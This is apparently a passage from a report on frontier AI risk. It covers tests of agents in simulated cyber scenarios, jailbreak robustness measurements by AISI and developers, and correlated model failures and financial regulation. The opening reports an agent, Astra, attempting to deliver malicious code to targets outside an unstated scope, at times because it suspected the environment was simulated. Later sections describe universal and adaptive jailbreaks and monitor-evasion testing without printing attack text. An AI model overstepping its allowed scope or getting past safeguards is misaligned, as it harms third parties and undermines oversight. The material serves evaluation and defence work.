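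The wording of the instructions also mattered. AISI's standard instructions listed the networks the agent could attack and did not mention the public internet. Souly and colleagues added one sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope. In the ten scenarios where the agent had overstepped most, attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. This fits OpenAI's observation that its models tend to assume an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. However, OpenAI's test also left a limit unstated, and Astra respected it.

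Astra's greater skill may explain some of the gap between it and Sol, because a supply-chain attack takes many steps and weaker models often got stuck early. Astra was also more suspicious of the simulation. It described its tools' results as fabricated in 89% of runs in the October study, compared with 24% for Sol, and it may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could get hurt. This suspicion probably isn't the whole explanation, because Astra often attacked while unsure whether its target was real, and some of the errors it claimed to find in the simulation did not exist. An earlier, less realistic version of AISI's test also produced less of this behaviour, in 60 of 499 runs (12%), although other details changed as well.

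Together, the tests suggest that Astra is safer than Sol when a restriction is explicit or the forbidden target is part of the system it is working on. They give much less reason to trust Astra with open internet access and vague limits. The furniture maker should therefore tell its agent explicitly that it may pay only approved accounts, and set the payment system to reject payments to any others in case the agent tries anyway.

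## How well safeguards withstand attack

People disagree widely about how easy it is to jailbreak a frontier model, partly because they measure different things. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher who attacks models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that jailbreaking looks very easy in social media posts and very hard in some companies' papers.

### What testers measure

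The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get forbidden help from the model. If testers send 1,000 disguised requests and the model helps with 30 of them, the rate is 3%. A developer can run such a test automatically on every new version of a model. As with refusal rates, the result depends on which attacks the testers chose, and also on what they count as a success.

Red-teamers can also record how many hours an expert needs to find a first universal jailbreak. This is closer to what a serious attacker cares about, because one such jailbreak works on a whole class of forbidden requests. Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric". Another expert might need half or twice as long, and the figure also depends on luck and on how much the developer tells the testers about its safeguards. It also includes only the time needed to discover the jailbreak. Anyone who obtains a finished one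 can use it within minutes, until the developer fixes the weakness.

A discovery rate is the number of jailbreaks found per hour of searching, and it is informative even when testers find nothing. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, its bug bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, according to IT Pro. If discoveries came at random, at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be

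P(none) = e^(−1000r)

This chance is 5% when r is 0.003, so the result is compatible with a rate of about one jailbreak every 333 hours. Ten people working eight hours a day would reach 333 hours in just over four days.

All of these measures depend on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. People use the word both for getting one mildly risky answer and for getting detailed help with every step of an attack, which is far harder. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

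Testers also check whether a jailbreak makes the model less capable, as the attacks on Claude Opus 4 did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such a check on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search had found. An attacker who got that jailbreak past the classifiers would have had almost the model's full ability.

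### Old attacks and attackers who adapt

A low success rate on a fixed list of old attacks mainly shows that the developer has dealt with those attacks. Suppose a developer trains its model to resist 1,000 known jailbreaks and cuts their success rate from 40% to 1%. An attacker has no reason to keep sending the 990 that now fail, and will instead adjust each attempt based on how the model responded to the last one. The 1% figure is almost no help in estimating how long an attacker would need to succeed this way.

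A fixed list of attack prompts can also exaggerate the difference between two models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on prompts that automated attackers had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did worse than Astra, which OpenAI says it expected because the prompts were designed to work on earlier models. To check whether Astra could also resist attacks unlike those it was trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It also ran a separate test with attackers that adapt during a conversation, and gave the model credit only if it avoided unsafe help in every one of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too, which is better evidence of progress than its score on the fixed list.

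*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two Claude models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost always failed, while adaptive attacks, which kept revising themselves, accounted for most of the successes. An average over all four families would hide this difference, which matters because an attacker would choose the most effective method.

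OpenAI got a similar result when it attacked Astra with the safeguards on. Neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations of them led to a successful exploit on OpenAI's benchmark. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found jailbreaks that the earlier tests had missed. These got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI had to add protections against them.

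The same problem affects tests of the monitors that watch agents. In November 2026 AISI published a case study showing that the choice of attack policy, the rule a simulated attacker follows, can make such tests misleading.

### Minutes, hours and uneven protection

The most systematic public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has worked with the leading developers to attack their models before and after release. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information roughly as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

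But the jailbreaks had become much harder to find. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests related to biological misuse. On the older system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. On the newer one, the expert had to develop a new attack, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

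The 40-fold increase is a real improvement, because leaving a public attack unfixed makes a model very easy to exploit. But not every attacker would have to spend seven hours, because if the second jailbreak had leaked before the developer fixed it, other people could have used it about as quickly as the first. AISI also measured only whether the model complied, not whether a novice could have understood the answers and acted on them.

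AISI found equally large differences between developers and between kinds of harm. The table combines its comparison with two others from Davies. The times are approximate and come from one team of experts.

| What the testers compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
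| One model, on different kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The model in the last row was about 30 times harder to jailbreak on biology than on other subjects. A school choosing a homework tutor would learn very little from the five-hour figure, since its pupils are more likely to encounter harassment or self-harm advice than help with a pathogen. The extra classifiers that developers have built for a few subjects don't cover the others, and even within a protected subject, AISI found that a model answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

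AISI attributes these differences mostly to how much effort a company puts into its safeguards. It found only a weak relationship between capability and robustness, although some researchers had expected smarter models to be harder to jailbreak because they should be better at recognising a trick. Using data from a public attack competition it ran with Gray Swan, AISI compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies describes a slight upward trend, far too small to explain a 40-fold change. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the classifier monitoring it is much weaker than the model.

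The last row of the table is better evidence that investment is the cause than the weak correlation with capability, which doesn't show this by itself. The same model lasted five hours on the subject its developer had chosen to protect and ten minutes on others. Targeted work can explain that difference, but capability can't, because it was the same in both cases.

### Tests since the trends report

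In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

That spring AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step requests in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI could not check how well the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration fault. OpenAI may well have fixed the weakness, but nobody outside the company had confirmed it.

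OpenAI put much more effort into its next release, GPT-5.6. It used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time, or about 80 years on one chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With safeguards on, the model at first solved 10% of the CyberGym tasks under the best jailbreak from those searches, and none after repairs. But OpenAI also reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. These worked on long agent tasks such as developing exploits and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced each one and added protections against it before launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

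OpenAI gave AISI help that a criminal would not have: the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that screens conversations, and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. An outsider would have to guess at all of this and might lose several accounts in the process, so "within hours" probably understates the effort a real attack would take. But AISI's testers had limited time, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale.

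The results for Astra, released in September, are more encouraging. Four private red-teaming firms, which also had inside feedback, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the model to do things OpenAI's policies forbid and still do them well. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. OpenAI's own searches had found new jailbreaks in Astra, so the four firms' result shows only that the safeguards are hard to break.

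Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes them as one model with different levels of safeguards. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI did not get to test that model before release, the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. Without such a test, the public has to rely more on the company's own account of its safeguards.

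The next version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its cybersecurity and biology safeguards as "strong", but the public has had less than a month to attack them. Google's Gemini 4 models are also only weeks or months old. If nobody has publicly broken a model after a few weeks, it may be robust, or attackers may not have tried hard yet.

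### Trying to prove that a classifier works

Red-teaming can show only that particular attacks failed, however long it goes on. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove something about all the inputs in a region at once. They trained three guard classifiers to detect toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and have at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the Llama model has eight billion, so all three are far smaller than a frontier model.

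Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and recorded the activations just before its final step. Like the activation probe described earlier, that step computes a score as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The researchers drew a box around the activations of the toxic texts and calculated the lowest score anywhere inside it. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier is certain to flag everything in the box.

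The calculation is quick because the lowest score is always at a corner. Suppose a classifier has only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. Among the toxic texts, the first activation ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4. The lowest total inside the box is

z_min = (2 × 1) + (−1 × 4) = −2

which gives a score of about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would miss a text at that corner, so the box fails the check.

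Every box the researchers tried failed in this way, for all three classifiers, including tighter boxes around smaller groups of texts. But a box can fail even if no real text lies in the part that fails. In the example, the actual toxic texts might all lie near (1, 0) and (3, 4), where the total is 2 and the score 0.88, which would leave the failing corner empty. Kezins and colleagues can't turn a point in the box back into text, so they can't tell whether any real sentence would fall in that corner.

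A looser check treats the toxic texts as a cloud of varying density and estimates how much of it the classifier would flag. At each classifier's best threshold, the estimate was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% with a much more cautious threshold, which would presumably also block more harmless text.

These figures are far from a guarantee for a commercial product. The method covers one kind of harm and checks only the last step of the classifier. A disguise could change a toxic request's activations so that it falls outside the region the proof covers. For Llama, a single box around the known toxic texts contained only 23% of new ones. The work is useful mainly because it shows that a classifier can score high on ordinary tests and still have gaps that those tests don't reveal. For now, developers have to rely on people trying to break their systems.

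### Are breakable safeguards worth having?

A sceptic could conclude from this record that safeguards offer only the appearance of protection. AISI jailbroke every system in its trends report, and it kept finding new cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had fixed earlier ones. Six hours of an expert's time would cost a criminal group a few thousand dollars at most, and a hostile state could easily afford it. The group could then share or sell the jailbreak. The safeguards also inconvenience honest users every day, and they may give governments and customers a false sense of security.

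Defenders of safeguards reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if a skilled attacker can get past it. They argue that most people who might misuse a model are not expert red-teamers, and that many will give up after several refusals or a closed account. OpenAI makes the same argument about hacking that Anthropic made about weapons that take many steps to build. It says serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker has much more work to do if each exchange needs its own jailbreak.

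This argument fails once somebody has a universal jailbreak, because the same technique then works on every exchange. OpenAI recognises this and concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks. Protection against long attacks is therefore only as good as those defences, which AISI has repeatedly bypassed.

The other main argument is that safeguards give defenders time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability will eventually be available without safeguards whatever the leading companies do. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay this, which creates an "adaptation buffer" much like the head start that early access gives defenders. A software company can use a few months to find and fix its worst security flaws. It is harder to see what a public health agency could do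 about a new pathogen in that time, so the argument is probably stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, even though safeguards are stronger in biology.

On current evidence, the criticism that safeguards are only for show is fair for a determined attacker on the many subjects where an expert can bypass them in ten minutes. It is much less convincing for a novice who wants help with a biological weapon. The novice would have to bypass safeguards that take an expert many hours to defeat, and would also have to recognise which of the model's answers were correct. For skilled attackers interested in hacking, safeguards seem to add a delay and a risk of getting caught, but they don't reliably prevent misuse. Before release, the developer has to judge how much risk remains after that delay.

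Better evidence could shift this view in either direction. Researchers could give a few hundred untrained people a fixed number of hours to get forbidden but harmless test answers out of a protected model. If hardly any succeeded, that would support the case for deterrence, but if many did, perhaps by finding ready-made jailbreaks online, the sceptics would be right about novices too. Investigations of real attacks could also show whether criminals move to less protected models. That would be evidence that safeguards deter people, although total harm might not fall if those models were nearly as good.

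Repeated tests by the same experts would show whether successive repairs make a model harder to break. If AISI needed six hours at first, 20 after one round of repairs and 100 after the next, the developer would be making attacks steadily harder. A time that stayed near six hours would mean the developer was only closing holes that somebody had already found. AISI's results on GPT-5.6 look more like this second pattern. For GPT-5.5, the configuration fault prevented even the first repeat test.

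## How one model's faults reach many users at once

When a developer changes a hosted model, every customer gets the change at once, whether it fixes a fault or introduces one. Suppose ten competing banks, with no staff or buildings in common, use one model to read loan applications, check payslips and recommend a decision. All ten then depend on the same supplier and are exposed to the same mistakes and weaknesses in the model.

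### How a fault spreads

A shared error usually begins in training. If the training data included few payslips from seasonal workers, the model might underestimate their income, and an applicant it misjudges at one bank will probably get the same wrong result at the other nine that use it. The system keeps running and each bank sees only a few odd refusals, so the error could last for years. To catch it, the banks would have to check a sample of refusals by hand and report what they find to the developer, who can look for a pattern across all ten.

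An attacker who finds hidden wording that makes a shared model approve a fake payslip can use it at every bank that relies on the model. Moving some banks to another developer's model may not stop this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that developers train on overlapping public text and sometimes start from the same base models, and that evasions can transfer between models. Even while the model remains vulnerable, the banks can limit the damage by warning each other quickly and requiring a person to approve large loans.

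An outage is easier to notice. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 severe incidents in language model services into four kinds: failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Any of these could stop work at all ten banks within minutes. If the banks then switch to the same backup service, the sudden demand might overload that too. The banks need reserve capacity tested under load, or staff who can handle urgent applications while the rest wait.

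A withdrawal lasts longer. A model can go off the market suddenly, as Fable 5 temporarily did, or its developer can retire it. This affects researchers too. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study of how models coordinate, left out two models that had been deprecated by the time of the analysis. Waiting doesn't help the banks, which have to move to another model and repeat their tests. That is much easier if they had notice and had already tried a replacement.

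A developer can also change a model's behaviour without telling anyone, by updating the model or one of its classifiers under the same name. The banks' software keeps running, but the model might now be stricter with self-employed applicants. Software updates can spread fast. *The Flattening*, a student prize essay (Hatmi, 2026), cites the CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in 78 minutes. A shift in a model's judgement is less obvious than a crash and might take weeks to notice. Developers can contain such changes by giving each version a fixed name and trying updates on a few customers first. A bank can rerun the same hundred old applications every day and investigate if the answers change.

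### Agents that react alike

Many agents can also do harm together when none of them is faulty. Suppose the ten banks use agents to manage their bonds. After a worrying news report, each agent might have a sensible reason to sell, but when all ten sell, the price drops, which gives them another reason to sell.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more traders doesn't necessarily smooth this out. They split each trade into a part that moves the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If N traders' remainders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

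(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks only the first term. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found that the remainders were correlated, more strongly among more capable models. Having the same developer made no significant difference to the correlation. The second term was 0.010 and a single model's variance was 0.021, so even an unlimited number of such traders would remove only about half of the variance.

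They then simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. With sound information, adding more model traders brought the price closer to its true value. But in a market made up only of model traders, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline when all of them kept receiving the same false commentary that the asset was overvalued by 25–30%. This was a severe test, because the commentary also told them to trade on the lower value.

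Agents can also cause a bank run. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had fifteen agents, all using the same model, act as depositors who could withdraw their money or leave it in. The bank failed in 77% of simulations, although it could have survived if enough depositors had stayed. When depositors could form coalitions whose members had to keep their money in unless they gave notice, the bank failed in 26%. The researchers made the bank fragile on purpose, so these rates don't predict real bank runs. But they suggest that rules about how agents interact can make such failures less common without changing the model. Limits on the speed or size of trades might work similarly.

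A Federal Reserve experiment suggests that language models copy other traders less than finance professionals do. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) used language models to repeat a study in which 32 professionals had to weigh private information against other traders' actions. The models acted on their private information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But agents that share a model and a news feed can act alike without copying anyone. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, concludes that nobody has tested which effect is stronger in live markets.

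### What a common cause does to the odds

Suppose each of the ten banks faces a 1% chance of a serious model failure in a given year. If they use separate models that fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. If they all use one model and fail only when it does, the chance is 1%. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 either way, so a regulator who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference.

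Real systems usually fall between these extremes. Separate models might run in the same data centre, for example. Let s be the share of each bank's risk that comes from a common cause. Then

chance that all ten fail ≈ s × 0.01 + ((1 − s) × 0.01)^10

The second term is so small that the answer is practically s × 1%. The table uses s = 0.1 for the middle case.

| | Independent models | One-tenth of the risk shared | One shared model |
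|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10^-20 | 0.1% | 1% |

Even a small common cause therefore removes nearly all of the protection that independence seemed to offer. The shared model's one advantage is that most years pass without a failure. Whether it is worse overall depends on how much more damage failures do when they happen together than when they happen separately. If one bank stops lending, its customers can go to another, but if all ten stop, customers cannot borrow from any of them, so ten simultaneous failures do more than ten times the damage of one.

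### One algorithm for every decision

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a crop that a single disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden failure. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under certain conditions, each firm does best by choosing the algorithm, yet they hire worse candidates on average than if both had used their own rankings.

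An invented example shows how this can happen. One of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally unsuitable. A firm's own ranking puts the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The algorithm manages 60%, 20% and 20%. If both firms use it, they hire its top two, so one of them gets the excellent candidate 80% of the time. If they use their own rankings, the firm that chooses first succeeds half the time. When it fails, the other firm has an independent chance, and ranks the excellent candidate above the remaining one 62.5% of the time:

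0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.8125

The less accurate rankings find the excellent candidate about 81% of the time. But if only one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance of finding that candidate rises from about 41% to 47.5%, and its rival's falls to 37.5%. The rival can get back to 40% by switching too, which leaves both firms slightly worse off than before. The loss is small here, and a much better algorithm would remove it.

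*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looks at the people whom algorithms judge. It measures how often every system fails the same person, divided by how often that would happen by chance. If two systems fail 10% and 20% of people, both would fail 2% by chance. If both actually fail 6%, the measure is 3. The researchers trained small models on US census data to predict outcomes such as employment and health insurance. Training the models on the same people's records generally raised the measure but hardly changed average accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the effect.

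Their results for shared foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. Image classifiers built on one shared model were less likely to fail the same people than classifiers trained from scratch. These models were much smaller than today's, but the result is a good reason not to assume that sharing a component always makes failures more alike.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture excludes more people. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates go without one however many algorithms employers use, and a candidate whom the first employer passes over may be the next employer's top choice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. This defence of monoculture is weaker for the ten banks if they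 lend to everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. An applicant whom the shared model underrates would then get no loan from any of them, and that rejection would not necessarily free up a loan for someone else.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using several models reduces errors only if they err on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. Buyers who choose the most accurate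 models are therefore more likely to get models that make the same errors.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real CVs, then ran a simulation in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. In another simulation with a fixed number of jobs, the applicants who were hired did better when firms shared one model, because they tended to receive several offers and could choose the employer they preferred.

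Some of the agreement between models may arise because even unrelated models tend to fail hard questions and pass easy ones. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* and adjusted for question difficulty, the excess agreement shrank greatly or even reversed. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so they could not tell whether a question was hard or the models all shared a weakness.

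For a bank choosing a backup model, whether both models misread the same payslip matters more than why they do. The error gets past both of them whether the payslip was hard to read or the models had similar training. Developers have more reason to care about the cause, because more varied training data would help only with errors that come from similar training.

### What a second supplier adds

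A second supplier helps most during an outage or after a model is withdrawn, because it is useful then even if both suppliers' models make the same errors. If each of two services is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their outages are independent, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a cloud provider that both rely on, they are down together for more than nine hours a year. A bank should therefore ask what its suppliers have in common before it pays for two.

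Adding a second or third model reduces errors less than it would if the models failed independently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. An earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that human programmers' errors aren't independent either.

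A simple formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models used as judges. At that correlation, nine votes are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. A vote that includes weaker models can also be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

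No method of choosing among models' answers can succeed when all of the answers are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 maths questions, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only 2.3%, so a buyer who compares suppliers two at a time may underestimate how often they will all fail. But with only 17 such questions, a few mistakes in the answer key would change the result noticeably.

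A bank can also run each application through a second model and send it to a person whenever the two models disagree. This catches errors that only one model makes, but misses cases where both give the same wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' first test, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Choosing dissimilar models might help, but the evidence is thin. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for measured diversity gave identical wrong answers slightly less often, though the margin of error included zero difference. In Hatmi's simulation, spreading AI systems across suppliers and parts of an organisation cut the worst losses by about 15%, but this figure depends on the essay's assumptions.

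### When one shared model is safer

Using several models costs a bank more money, because it has to test, secure and monitor each one. Adding a second model can also give attackers an easier target if it is weaker than the first. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that some developers' models are much easier to jailbreak than others.

Running an open model in-house removes the dependence on a supplier but brings other faults. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined problems reported by users of three open model families and traced 58–74% of them to the computing environment or how users had set up the model. A small bank may well make more such mistakes than a specialist supplier.

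A single model is also easier to study and repair. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find when one algorithm determines every outcome than when many interact. Once someone finds a fault, one developer can fix it for everyone, if it responds quickly and the fix doesn't introduce another fault.

The earlier arithmetic shows how much better the shared model has to be. Let p be each separate model's chance of failure, s the share of that risk with a common cause, and q the shared model's chance of failure. Sharing reduces the average number of failures if q < p, but it reduces the chance that all ten banks fail together only if

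q < s × p

If p is 1% and s is 0.1, the shared model's chance of failure has to be below 0.1%, a tenth of each separate model's. If s is 0.5, it only has to be below 0.5%. Evidence that models make similar mistakes therefore strengthens the case for sharing one good model, because separate models are less independent than they seem.

That reasoning applies mainly to errors. Outages and withdrawals depend more on the supplier than on how the model reasons, so they can be nearly independent across suppliers, which makes a second supplier more valuable. Diversity is also worthwhile when the alternatives are nearly as good and a simultaneous failure would leave customers with nowhere else to go. The banks' best backup may be older software that applies fixed rules. It would handle fewer applications, but it would be unlikely to make the same errors as the model, and it would keep working if the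 developer withdrew the model.

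## Finance, health, infrastructure and government

The damage from a shared fault depends on what work organisations have handed over to models and how quickly they could take it back. The evidence is strongest for banks, because financial regulators have measured this more carefully than most, and thinner for hospitals, utilities and government departments.

### What financial firms have handed over

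The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey of its kind, run with another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, gives the main figures. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all the AI systems firms reported, up from 17% in 2022, and 53% of the systems firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. These important systems are only about 7% of the total, though there are more of them than two years ago. The survey covers all machine learning, so it does not measure reliance on large language models specifically.

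Firms understand the systems they buy much less well than those they build. About 24% reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for their own, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A bank that relies on these might not learn that a model had changed until it saw the model's answers change.

Supply is also concentrated, with three suppliers accounting for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. Only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and the data are self-reported.

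Few of these firms let agents act freely. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% used agents to support decisions people still controlled, 46% let agents act within set restrictions, and 2% gave them broad autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, as 凤凰网 reports.

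A wave of selling by similar AI agents remains hypothetical. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned in November 2026 that agents responding to the same information could move deposits and investments faster than banks and regulators could react. The Bank is studying this risk with the Bank for International Settlements in Project Logos, which puts agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market.

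### Failures and scenarios in finance

Most recorded failures are more ordinary. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms report serious technology incidents to regulators. The first annual report on these incidents attributed about a third of the failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That figure covers every kind of technology, so it reflects dependence on suppliers in general more than anything specific to AI.

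The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) set out three scenarios for how frontier AI might affect cyber risk. In the mildest, defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. Even then, firms might come to rely on a handful of frontier developers for their defences, which would create a new concentration of risk. In the middle scenario, large firms adapt, but an attack on a smaller shared supplier, or a precautionary shutdown of its services, disrupts several of them at once. Problems in energy or telecoms could have the same effect. In the worst scenario, attackers quickly get much better tools, unfixed flaws pile up, and suppliers can't help all their customers at the same time. Disruption could then spread through payments and trading.

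The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has similar worries. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, who also heads the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers that the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk was the most immediate concern (FSB, 2026). Bailey also asked firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits many firms, or technology they share, at the same time (Martin, 2026).

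Regulators can't yet tell how close any of this is. The FSB's (2025) report on monitoring AI includes a case study of financial firms' reliance on a few critical suppliers. It covers how important each supplier is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a firm could replace the supplier. But the FSB found that dependence on third parties and correlation between markets are particularly hard to monitor, because data are limited and suppliers disclose little.

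Borrowing to build AI is a separate risk. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

### Which suppliers financial regulators can reach

Regulators have traditionally supervised banks and left the banks to manage their suppliers. This works badly when many banks share a supplier, because no single bank can demand much of it or see the combined risk. The EU's DORA and the UK's critical third parties regime let regulators oversee the most important suppliers directly.

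Under DORA, firms keep registers of their technology contracts. EU supervisors used these registers to identify critical suppliers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes. They published the first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) says the list includes large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and makers of specialised financial technology. The supervisors considered how much a large failure at a supplier would disrupt the financial system, how important the supplier's customers were, and how heavily those customers relied on it.

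In 2026, the UK Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the country's first critical third parties. Regulators were due to start overseeing them on 13 July. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), these companies must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents. The banks remain responsible for choosing suppliers and planning for supplier failures.

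Google and Microsoft also build models, but they are on the UK list for their cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, UK regulators can ask Amazon how it would restore the service after a data-centre fire, but the regime gives them no equivalent power over Anthropic if it retires the model or makes a classifier stricter.

This gap may close in the EU. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a Paris event on 2 December 2026 indicated that DORA would likely cover specialist AI developers. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) links this to banks' growing dependence on such companies.

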